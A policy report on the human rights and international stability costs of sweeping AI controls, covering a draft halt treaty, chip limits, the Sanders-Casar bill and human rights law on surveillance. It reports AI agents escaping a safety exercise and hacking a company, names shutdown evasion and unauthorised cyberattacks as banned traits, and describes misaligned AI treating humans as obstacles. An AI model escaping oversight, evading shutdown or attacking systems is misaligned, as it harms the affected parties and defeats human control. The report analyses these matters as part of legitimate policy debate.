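# The human rights and international stability costs of sweeping controls on AI

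## The argument and its terms

Some AI researchers, campaigners and legislators want governments to stop companies from building AI systems far more capable than people. Their proposals range from national bans to a worldwide treaty with inspections, tracking of computer chips, limits on research and, as a last resort, force. Critics answer that such measures would take away basic freedoms and could lead to repression or war, and that the danger is too uncertain to justify them. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on a British bill with the same aim.

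### Why some people fear advanced AI

Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing it line by line. A training run is an automated process that feeds the system data and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its performance. The largest systems have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Training them takes a lot of computing power, or compute, most of which comes from specialised chips. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips carry out.

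Nobody sets an AI system's weights by hand, so nobody can directly give it a goal or be certain how it will act in situations unlike its training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, rest much of their case on this point. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to the development of more capable AI. They fear superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI*, a wary essay from 2025, traces the fear to two ideas. The first is that a superintelligence might have goals that differ from ours (misalignment). The second is that more resources and fewer obstacles would help it reach any goal, and humans could be both a resource and an obstacle.

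The result could be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. The second part of that definition matters to the dispute because a world dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would arguably qualify too.

Informed people disagree widely about how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, has put the chance at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, considers it less likely than an asteroid strike, as New Humanist reports.

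### The five premises

Critics seldom lay their case out in numbered steps. Assembled from several of them, it goes like this:

1. Controls strong enough to exclude the feared outcome must be global, coercive and lasting.
2. Such controls seriously restrict people's rights.
3. They make lasting tyranny or war more likely.
4. The danger is too uncertain to carry costs of that size.
5. Milder measures are available.

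The conclusion is that sweeping controls are unjustified, or at least that they need far stronger evidence than exists.

Advocates of a halt state premise 1 themselves. Scher and colleagues want their halt to bind every country and to last for decades if necessary. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also calls for a global halt to all dangerous AI activity, lasting for years or longer. The reasoning is that if one country carries on, it can build what everyone else gave up. But the premise applies only to people who want to *exclude* that outcome. Someone content to make it less likely can ask for much less. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed laws in November 2026 to slow the most advanced work, while calling a full stop "infeasible and undesirable", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. The critics' argument hardly applies to a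 position like his.

The costs in premises 2 and 3 differ in kind. The loss of rights would be constant and would begin on the first day, whether or not anything else went wrong. Tyranny and war are further disasters that might or might not follow. The words "more likely" in premise 3 also imply a comparison, and critics tend not to say with what. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but they think the present course carries more of it, because governments could use unrestrained AI for mass surveillance and police-state oppression. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, hold that the greatest risks of a technology come from the people who control it. That is as much a reason to worry about a handful of companies and governments with no authority above them as about a world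 authority in charge of all the chips.

Premise 4 comes in two versions that are hard to reconcile. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that forecasts more than ten years out are almost useless for policy, and asks whether governments should halt progress over risks that nobody can accurately quantify. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that any path to extinction would pass a number of checkpoints, which would show when the "hypothetical risk" had become pressing. The first version implies that nobody can know how large the danger is, which undercuts low estimates as much as high ones, while the second implies that people would find out in time.

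Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion also needs a rule for weighing them, and much of the disagreement is about which rule to use. The natural rule is that a measure is unjustified if, compared with the next best measure, it does more harm than it can be expected to prevent. Advocates of a halt use a different rule. Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry and others already take strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely.

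### Thierer's statement of the case

Nearly all of the five premises were in place by June 2023, when Adam Thierer published *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer 2023), a 31-page study for the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. He was responding to a wave of proposals, including an open letter asking laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. He argued mainly against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that some future technology might be so destructive that only far stronger policing and global governance could contain it.

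*About R Street* describes the R Street Institute's mission as support for free markets and limited, effective government. In earlier work on AI, the institute recommended "permissionless innovation", under which developers may generally build things without asking a regulator first. Treating freedom to build as the default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction, though it doesn't make Thierer wrong.

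Thierer asks two questions. How practical is global control? And could the attempt to control AI create different and even bigger existential risks?

He uses the record of arms control to argue that sweeping controls on AI would be impractical. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly developed biological weapons on a massive scale. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning land mines. He argues that AI should be even harder to control because code is intangible and researchers can do AI work at home on consumer hardware. Governments were also spending heavily on computing while campaigners were asking them to restrain it, so he expects them to ignore the request.

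Thierer's point about hardware is the weakest of these. Scher and colleagues reply that the most advanced systems need thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, and that inspectors can count chips. His point holds up better for small systems, and Scher and colleagues concede that developers keep getting more capability from the same compute, so small systems may not stay safe.

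*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives reason to doubt Thierer's claim that states will never agree. It assumes that states act purely out of self-interest and finds that a moratorium becomes a state's best strategy once the harm from losing control of AI is great enough relative to the other things at stake. The paper cites the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries voiced concern about catastrophic AI risks, as a sign that governments are moving that way. But signing a declaration is much easier than giving up a weapon that a rival may be building. The model shows that agreement depends on what governments come to believe, so Thierer's "never" is too strong, but this doesn't make agreement likely.

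The second question is more important for this subject. It concerns what economists and lawyers call a risk-risk trade-off, in which a measure that lowers one risk raises another. Thierer uses a narrower term, risk substitution, from a 1995 chapter by John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, who define it as the replacement of one bad outcome by another in the same population. He applies the term to a country that freezes its own AI capabilities and so exposes itself to hostile states that do not. He also argues that worldwide monitoring of research could end in "highly repressive state controls" on communication and movement, that covert sabotage of a rival's AI programme could set off an escalation, and that a block on innovation could cost the world technologies that would have reduced other dangers. The broader term fits better because some of these harms would fall on people outside the population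 the measure was meant to protect, such as the citizens of a country under attack.

In Thierer's account, global control could fail to stop dangerous uses of AI and still lead to global tyranny, because enforcing it would require sweeping surveillance. The science behind harmful and beneficial robotics is largely the same, so inspectors could not watch only for the harmful kind. They would have to monitor scientists in real time and judge every possible use of their work. Honest researchers, afraid of losing trade secrets or of trouble with officials, would drop useful projects. This is a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or research because they fear being watched or punished. Rogue states and groups would meanwhile ignore the rules, so the world would suffer most of the harm of control and get little of the safety. Thierer concludes that policymakers must reject global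 bans and mass surveillance as "unworkable and unwise". He prefers dialogue, voluntary standards and looser forms of cooperation.

Thierer closes with Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that human life, and perhaps all life on the planet, would end before the century was out unless a single world government held all the major weapons of war. No such government appeared, and humanity survived. Thierer's own summary, *Do we need global government to address AI risk?* (2023), adds that trying to unite the world in this way would have carried existential risks that Russell never seriously considered. That point is fair. Russell was wrong to be so certain, but humanity's survival doesn't show that the risk was small, since a world with a one-in-three chance of nuclear war would probably have survived too.

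Later in 2023, Thierer stated the argument most briefly in *Articles by Adam Thierer*, writing that some policymakers were about to accept a "very real" existential risk, authoritarian control over computation and science, to avoid a hypothetical one. The argument relies heavily on this contrast between real and hypothetical risks. Authoritarian governments existed and superintelligence did not, but *worldwide* authoritarian control of computing did not exist either, so a fair comparison has to treat it as a forecast too.

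### What makes a control sweeping

Thierer calls the measures he opposes "extreme", a word that already implies they go too far. This report uses the more neutral "sweeping" for controls that are broad in scope, backed by coercion and meant to last. A further test is reversibility, meaning how easily a later government could undo the measure and how much of the damage would remain. Four cases show how the tests work.

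| Measure | Scope | Coercion | Duration | Reversibility | Sweeping? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory safety audits | A few leading developers | Fines or a blocked release | Standing | High: a legislature can repeal them | No |
| Chip register | One kind of hardware, in many countries | Penalties for hiding chips | Standing | Fair, though governments keep the data | Borderline |
| Ban on publishing certain research | Anyone who works on the subject | Criminal law | Years or decades | Low: abandoned work is hard to recover | Yes, if worldwide and open-ended |
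| Air strike on a data centre | One site | Lethal force | Hours | None for the dead | Not by itself |

Audits are clearly not sweeping controls. Amodei's proposals combine them with a government power to block unsafe models, but would bind only a small number of very large companies. The proposals would come closer to being sweeping if every developer of every model needed prior approval.

The effect of a register of AI chips depends on what governments add to it. A list of who owns which chips resembles an aircraft register. Scher and colleagues also want intelligence agencies to help find the chips and monitors to check what the owners do with them. With these additions, the register would become the foundation of a sweeping control and make the next restriction easier to impose.

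The scope of a control depends on what it restricts, where and for how long, as well as on how many people it affects. Scher and colleagues describe their research limits as narrowly targeted, and the limits might affect few scientists. But their publication ban would restrict what people may investigate and tell each other, in every participating country, for as long as the halt lasted. A three-month embargo on the details of one security flaw would be much narrower.

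The air strike is severe but not sweeping in scope or duration. It is the most violent of the four, but it hits one place and is over in hours. A standing threat to strike any unlicensed data centre anywhere is sweeping, because it covers every country and lasts as long as the ban it enforces.

The same tests apply to the current dispute over the American bill. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence, temporarily halt work on certain advanced models and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years. It was still in committee when Tom's Guide described it, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive it in January. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes the bill because the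 ban would be permanent and would bind only the United States. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, is open to a temporary pause, even one of several years. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects to the bill's scope because, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would outlaw. A sunset clause might therefore satisfy Marcus, but it would not address Reason's complaint.

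### A strong claim and a weak one

People who make this argument sometimes mean that sweeping controls on AI are never justified, and sometimes only that anyone proposing such controls must account for the harm they could do to human rights and international stability. The two claims need very different support.

The weak claim needs only premise 2 or premise 3. If sweeping controls seriously restrict rights, or make tyranny or war more likely, then an honest case for them has to include those harms, however uncertain the danger from AI is and whether or not milder measures would be enough. Few supporters of sweeping controls would object. Scher and colleagues, for example, list authoritarian risk, lost benefits and the exposure of sensitive information among the downsides of their own treaty. New Humanist's essay also makes the weak claim. It argues that governments should act on AI, but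 through laws that are open to challenge, limited in scope and reversible. The weak claim affects how a treaty should be drafted, but it can't rule one out.

The five premises are not enough to establish the strong claim that such controls are never justified. Premise 4 depends on present evidence, so if uncertainty is the reason to refuse a ban, a clear demonstration of the danger would remove that reason. Premise 5 could fail if milder measures were tried and didn't work. To defend the strong claim, a critic would have to show that no possible evidence could justify such controls, or else hold that some rights must not be traded away whatever the stakes. A critic who takes the second position no longer needs premises 4 and 5, but has to defend putting those rights ahead of preventing human extinction.

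Thierer writes about global bans and mass surveillance in categorical terms, but he also says that precautionary restraints are most justifiable when harms are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic. He accepts that robotic weapons may need some precautionary regulation. By that standard, his objection to an AI ban should weaken as the evidence of danger grows.

Most serious critics seem to hold a position in between, that sweeping controls are unjustified *on the evidence so far*. The five premises are meant to support this conclusion, and it needs all of them. Without premise 1, a less drastic version of the controls might be enough. Without 2 and 3, there is little harm from the controls to weigh against the danger. Without 4, the danger may justify that harm, and without 5, the only alternative to sweeping controls may be to accept the risk. Advocates of a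 halt grant the first premise and much of the second but dispute the other three.

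## What a halt to advanced AI would require

The critics' first premise is that controls strong enough to rule out an AI catastrophe must be global, coercive and lasting. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is detailed enough to test this premise. They had an interest in keeping the burdens of a halt low, so the draft contains only powers they considered necessary. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) issued a *Summary* in May 2026 that goes through the treaty's fifteen articles one at a time. The treaty is only a proposal, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does not yet exist.

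### The draft treaty step by step

The United States and China would be the treaty's founding members and sit on its Executive Council, which would decide by unanimous consent. Other countries would join later, but the two founders might remain the council's only members. A technical body under the council would track chips, inspect sites and adjust the limits as AI changes. In an emergency, the body's director-general could act alone to change a key limit for up to thirty days.

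Nobody could do a training run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to give the technical body its code, access to its data and an estimate of the run's size, then get approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. The technical body would monitor the run and could pause it. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. A separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, the further training of a model after its main run.

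These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP. People could keep using such models, but nobody could lawfully train another that large. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model.

Inspectors can't enforce a limit on training unless they know where the chips are, so the treaty caps the computing power anyone may keep outside a monitored site at the equivalent of 16 H100s. Sixteen of these Nvidia AI chips cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares that much computing power to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory, so the rule would bind some academics as well as companies.

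Police and intelligence services would find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, tips from informants and inspections at short notice. Scher and colleagues reject a voluntary register because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Once the chips were in monitored sites, inspectors would have continuing physical access to check that nobody was using them for forbidden training. A site would have to close if inspectors couldn't verify this. Chip factories would have to accept monitoring or shut down, and sales of advanced chips would need approval.

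The research rules go further than the chip rules. Signatories would have to stop work on methods that make general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. The restrictions would also cover training spread across many sites, more efficient AI chips and new ways of making them. The technical body could place some of this work under review and prohibit the rest. Signatories could not conduct, assist, encourage or share prohibited research. Work on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars could continue.

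Each country would need an agency to enforce these rules at home. Officials would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and draw on intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden work. Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in permitted training runs, which would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

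MIRI cites as a precedent the "born secret" doctrine of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which certain information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it exists, whoever thought of it. The comparison is apt but not very reassuring, because a physicist can usually tell whether a paper concerns weapon design, while a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may also make a general one cheaper. The draft forbids methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", and the technical body's own staff decide what counts as significant. The body would also keep the details of its tests on new models secret by default, so outsiders would struggle to check whether a tighter limit was justified.

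A signatory accused of cheating would have five days to respond. If the council confirmed the violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. Countries outside the treaty would face export controls from the start. If they pursued superintelligence, they would also face asset restrictions, visa bans and finally cyber or military attacks on the project. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but the others could use that time to make sure it did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence.

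The draft has no end date. Signatories would review it every three years. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after alignment researchers have spent years solving problems and agree on which methods work. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

They also estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about anyone else, they would gain perhaps a couple of years. Both estimates date from 2025 and are rough, but they support the critics' claim that a halt has to be global.

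### What sixteen chips can do

Some arithmetic shows how the limit on chips and the limits on training fit together. Suppose that an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, which is about 40% of its rated speed in a common number format. Sixteen of them perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. The time they need to reach each threshold is then:

- 10^22 FLOP: 10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days.
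- 10^23 FLOP: about six months.
- 10^24 FLOP: about five years.

A training run on a small, lawful cluster could therefore reach the size that requires approval in less than three weeks, with no inspector monitoring the chips. From then until the fifth year, the treaty would depend on the owner's honesty, informants and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues can accept this gap because a small cluster is so slow. Sixteen chips would need five years to do what about 320 could do in 90 days, and a group of 320 would have to be in a monitored site.

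The protection weakens if people can link small clusters. Ten owners with 16 chips each could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months if linking their chips caused no slowdown. The actual slowdown depends on the training method, which is why the treaty restricts research on distributed training.

### Why the controls tend to widen

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued, a limit that was safe in the first year of the treaty would be too loose a few years later. After a little over two years, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce the same capability as a run of 10^25 FLOP today.

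A limit on chips also becomes less effective as training requires less compute. If a model can be trained today on 1,000 chips in a given time, and the compute it needs falls by a factor of *r* each year, then 16 chips will be enough to train it in the same time after ln(1,000 ÷ 16) ÷ ln(*r*) years.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until a 1,000-chip task fits on 16 chips |
|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.8 years |
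| Sixfold | 2.3 years |
| Sixtyfold | 1.0 year |

The top and bottom rows are the ends of the range that *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) takes from several estimates published since 2024. A range that wide makes a treaty awkward to draft, because inspectors might have to lower the limit on private clusters after one year or after nearly four. All of these figures assume that progress continues as before, but a halt would presumably slow it by stopping much of the research behind it.

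If the research did continue, the limit would eventually affect ordinary people. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. If the computing power needed for a task fell threefold each year, a task that needs 16 H100s could run on one home computer in roughly four years, and a task that needs 1,000 could do so in about eight. Scher and colleagues want a halt that can last for decades.

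Scher and colleagues would ban research as well as large training runs, though they call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and say that they are not excited about the prospect. Their main reason is that if governments limited only the size of training runs, better algorithms would go on raising capabilities until officials had to monitor home computers. They doubt that anyone could do that, and they think it would be morally undesirable even if someone could. The research ban is partly meant to avoid such monitoring by restricting some thousands of specialists instead of watching everyone who owns a computer.

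They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress at once. Inspectors would have some warning that the limits were becoming too loose if improvement were steady, but might have none before a jump. A very different approach to AI might need so little compute that counting chips would no longer help.

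The logic is sound if progress is anywhere near as fast as these estimates imply, because a halt that controlled hardware but not research would have to become more intrusive every year or stop working. Whether a research ban would hold is much less certain, because someone doing research is harder to find than a data centre. Barnett, who works at MIRI and supports the same general plan, accepts that enforcement may be difficult, since researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate and governments may not open their classified programmes to foreign inspectors.

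### The cost of waiting

In his August 2026 paper, Barnett examines whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to do so later. He lists fifteen developments that could prevent this or make it harder, from chip smuggling to lobbying by AI companies. He classes five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. These classifications are judgements, and he doesn't estimate how likely each development is.

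A company may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run a copy, and this difference is the most important part of the argument. As long as no existing model is dangerous in itself, governments can watch the large training sites and let everyone use the models. Once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, or that could do the research needed to build such a model, governments would also have to control its use, which would mean watching small clusters they could previously ignore.

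Nobody has a method for proving to a suspicious rival that every copy of a deleted model is gone. The developer will have made many copies during training, and the weights of even the largest freely available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If the developer had published the weights, thousands of people might already have them.

Other kinds of delay also lead to more intrusion. If distributed training improves, governments may need to lower the limit on private clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious data traffic. If chips spread to many small owners, governments will have to search more to find them. If rival states stop trusting the devices that monitor chips, they may insist on seeing everything the chips run. As a last resort, they might disconnect the chips, which would also take away the benefits of existing AI.

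Some evidence suggests that the most important of these changes has begun. Barnett counts a system as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop catastrophically harmful AI. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. As Reason reports, METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. This doesn't show that AI systems can replace the researchers. But Scher and colleagues designed their treaty for a world in which no such system exists yet, and they say that controlling the use of trained models would require more invasive measures than those they drafted.

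Barnett wants governments to track chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, require tracking devices that owners can't switch off, and steer small buyers towards renting computing power instead of owning chips. He also favours compulsory reporting by AI companies and perhaps permanent inspectors. He describes the costs of these steps as relatively small, and he doesn't ask governments to halt AI now.

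These costs are small compared with those of a halt. But he says that the machinery for slowing or steering AI is largely the same as the machinery for stopping it. He sees this as an advantage because it lets governments delay the decision. A critic can reply that once a government has built the machinery, it will find it easier to use, for this purpose or another. Both points seem right, so anyone who worries about surveillance but thinks a halt may one day be necessary faces an uncomfortable choice. Preparing early gives governments powers they may never need, while waiting may mean they need much stronger ones in a hurry.

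### The political demands of autumn 2026

The bill from Sanders and Casar is the closest any of this has come to American law. When they announced it in early September, they cited a recent attack. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in this attack more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Sanders introduced S. 5493 in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. The bills went to the Senate commerce committee and the House oversight committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

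The bill's temporary pause covers systems that took at least 10^25 operations to train, ten times the ceiling in the MIRI treaty. Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy ones they had not yet released. Afterwards they would need the department's permission. According to Tom's Guide, the department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or make it inoperable.

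The permanent ban applies to systems based on what they can do, so its reach depends heavily on how it defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That wording would ban AI that is only as capable as a person. The House bill, as The Standard describes it, sets a higher threshold, covering AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

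But the bill also bans developing, deploying, possessing or funding any system with even one "precursor" trait that could lead to superintelligence. Reason counts six such traits and quotes the first as the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, from the Hong Kong news site HK01, gives further examples, including evading a shutdown command, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and improving the design of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Read literally, the ban on possession could reach someone who had merely downloaded such a model.

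The 20-year maximum sentence covers reckless as well as deliberate violations. HK01 reports that the sponsors modelled it on the penalty for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Employees who do not make the decisions could face a ten-year ban from the industry. The government could dissolve a company and seize its assets.

Some people inside the industry support the bill anyway, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, according to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The report gave the bill little chance in what was then a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, asked them to take up the pause and the ban on their first day. The sponsors would still have to reintroduce the bill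 in the new Congress and get it past President Trump, whose administration has ruled out compulsory licences for new models.

Casar has also suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. He told a podcast in November that such a bill might win Republican votes. It would target the development that Barnett considers especially hard to undo, and it could leave much of the rest of the industry alone. It would need to define recursive self-improvement, which the September bill mentions only once and never defines, according to Reason.

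Scher and colleagues estimate that a ban binding only the United States would delay advanced AI by a few months unless other countries followed. The sponsors recognise this problem, and their bill calls for international agreements. The British bill that Perrigo described has the same limit. National bans might still help to start negotiations. MIRI expects governments to reach a treaty in stages, beginning with domestic chip tracking, a joint promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, and mutual notice of large training runs.

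### Which powers come first

A halt would immediately require some of the powers that critics fear, but others would become necessary only if governments started late, people evaded the rules or the research ban failed.

| Power | When a halt needs it |
|---|---|
| Forbid or license large training runs | From the start |
| Find existing chips, move them to monitored sites and track new ones | From the start |
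| Inspect what those chips are doing | From the start |
| Restrict AI research and question researchers | From the start, if the halt is to last more than a few months |
| Control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment | From the start |
| Monitor clusters smaller than 16 chips | If training becomes much cheaper or works well across many small sites |
| Control how people use trained models | If somebody trains a model that is dangerous in itself |
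| Search internet traffic for hidden training | If people evade the limits through distributed training |
| Switch off AI chips altogether | If states stop trusting the monitoring |
| Impose sanctions on a country | If it refuses to stop |
| Attack a project by cyber or military means | If it continues after other methods have failed, or in an emergency |

Critics are right that a halt would be a sweeping control, because even the powers it needs at the start cover many countries, rely on police and intelligence work and have no fixed end. Their case is weaker when they treat surveillance of the general public as part of any halt. The MIRI draft does not restrict most household computers, and that could continue as long as a dangerous model still required a lot of compute.

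Whether advanced AI continued to require a lot of compute would depend mostly on the research ban, which is also the hardest part of the treaty to verify. If researchers secretly kept cutting the compute needed by a factor of three each year, then within about a decade governments would have to choose between monitoring home computers and giving up the halt, even if they had complied with every other rule.

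## Which rights are at stake and how the law tests limits on them

Human rights law allows governments to restrict most rights for a good enough reason, so a control on AI isn't unlawful merely because it restricts one. The critics' second premise is that sweeping controls would restrict rights seriously. Courts have a fairly settled way of deciding when a restriction goes too far.

Most of the relevant rules come from two United Nations treaties of 1966, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR). The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, protects many of the same rights, and its court in Strasbourg has worked out in detail the tests for limits on them.

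| Right | Where it appears | What a sweeping control could do |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | ICCPR, Article 17 | Let inspectors see what people run on their chips, or let intelligence services watch researchers |
| Expression, including the freedom to seek and share information | ICCPR, Article 19 | Ban papers, code and talks about certain methods |
| Movement | ICCPR, Article 12 | Stop people with sensitive knowledge from leaving the country |
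| Property | Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Article 17; European Convention, Protocol 1, Article 1 | Make owners register, move or give up their chips |
| Fair trial | ICCPR, Article 14 | Convict people on secret technical or intelligence evidence |
| Taking part in science | ICESCR, Article 15 | Close whole lines of research |

Property has the weakest protection of the six rights. The ICCPR leaves it out, the Universal Declaration, which includes it, is not a binding treaty, and the European version of the right lets states control the use of property in the general interest. The right to take part in science also has limits. Article 15 of the ICESCR obliges states to respect the freedom that research needs, but in 2020 the UN committee that oversees the treaty endorsed precautions against unacceptable harm even where the science is uncertain.

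International human rights law gives researchers weak protection in the United States and China, the two countries that would run the draft halt and where it would matter most. The United States has ratified the ICCPR but not the ICESCR, and China has done the reverse, so they have neither covenant in common. American courts don't apply the ICCPR directly, so an American researcher would rely mainly on the US Constitution. No international court could hear a complaint from a researcher in either country against their own government.

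### The proportionality test

In 1984 a group of lawyers met in Siracusa, Sicily, to work out when a government may limit or suspend ICCPR rights. Their text, published as the United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), is not binding, but it is a standard guide. Combined with the practice of many courts, it gives a judge five questions to work through:

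1. *Legality.* Does a law already in force contain the restriction, and can people tell from it what they may not do?
2. *Legitimate aim.* Does the restriction serve an aim that the treaty accepts as a reason for limiting this right?
3. *Suitability.* Can the measure help to achieve that aim?
4. *Necessity.* Would something less restrictive work as well?
5. *Balance.* Is the gain large enough to justify the harm to the right?

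A measure that fails any step is unlawful, even if it passes the others. The state bears the burden of proving that the restriction is justified.

*Bartik v. Russia* (2006) illustrates the third step. Russia had refused a travel passport to a former employee of a rocket design bureau because he knew state secrets. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for him, partly because he could have passed on the secrets without going abroad. A government that kept AI researchers at home would face the same objection, since they could still send an algorithm abroad by email.

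The second step, showing that a limit serves a legitimate aim, is harder than it looks. Under the Siracusa Principles, national security covers only the defence of the nation against force or the threat of force, which fits a rival's AI weapon better than a laboratory accident. Public safety covers danger to people's lives, including from an accident, but Article 19 doesn't list it as a ground for limiting expression. A government that banned publications to prevent such an accident would have to rely on public order or on the rights of others, above all their right to life. Still, a court would be unlikely to reject preventing human extinction as an aim.

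The dispute over how likely the danger is matters mainly at the fifth step. A critic who shows that a law is too vague, or that a milder measure would achieve the same aim, wins without having to show that advanced AI is safe. A court would have to decide from the evidence in each case whether a milder measure would be enough.

### Limits on secret surveillance

Surveillance raises a special problem because people can't challenge it if they don't know about it. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the editor-in-chief of a publishing company complained to the European Court of Human Rights about Russia's system for tapping mobile phones. He couldn't show that anyone had listened to his calls, so the court examined the law itself and found that it violated his right to privacy.

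The judgment requires that whoever authorises targeted surveillance be able to check that there is reasonable suspicion against the person and that less intrusive means would not be enough. The order must identify a specific person or a single set of premises. A body independent of those carrying out the surveillance must then supervise it.

Russian practice fell far short of this. The security services could seek an interception order over "events or activities" that endangered national, military, economic or ecological security, and no law defined what those were. Judges could not see information about informers and in practice did not ask for supporting evidence. Some of their orders covered every telephone in an area. Phone companies also had to install equipment that gave the services direct access to all calls and kept no record of what they intercepted, so no supervisor could have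 discovered the abuses. But the court accepted that a state can't list every threat to national security in advance because some are hard to foresee, and a government worried about AI could use that point.

The rules are looser for bulk interception, in which an agency collects large quantities of communications and searches them afterwards. In *Case of Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights called for "end-to-end safeguards" instead of requiring suspicion of each person. An independent body must authorise the operation when the agency defines its purpose and scope, the operation must be supervised while it runs, and an independent body must be able to review it later. The British system failed partly because it had no independent authorisation. But bulk interception can be lawful if the safeguards are good enough, as the lawyers Neerhut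 and Hutson emphasised in *European Court of Human Rights holds that mass surveillance is not fundamentally incompatible with human rights law*.

The court also had to decide whether Britain could receive intercepted material from foreign intelligence services. The majority accepted the British rules, but the *Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judges Lemmens, Vehabović, Ranzoni and Bošnjak* (2021) disagreed on that point. A halt would depend on states sharing intelligence about hidden chips and forbidden research. If the rules on receiving such material were weak, a government could get from an ally information that its own law forbade it to collect.

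### Can a distant danger be an emergency?

When a restriction can't pass the ordinary test, a government may be able to suspend the right temporarily, which lawyers call derogation. Article 4 of the ICCPR allows this only during an officially proclaimed public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The government's measures may go only as far as the situation strictly requires and may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race or religion. The government must also tell the other parties to the treaty, through the UN Secretary-General, which rights it has suspended and why.

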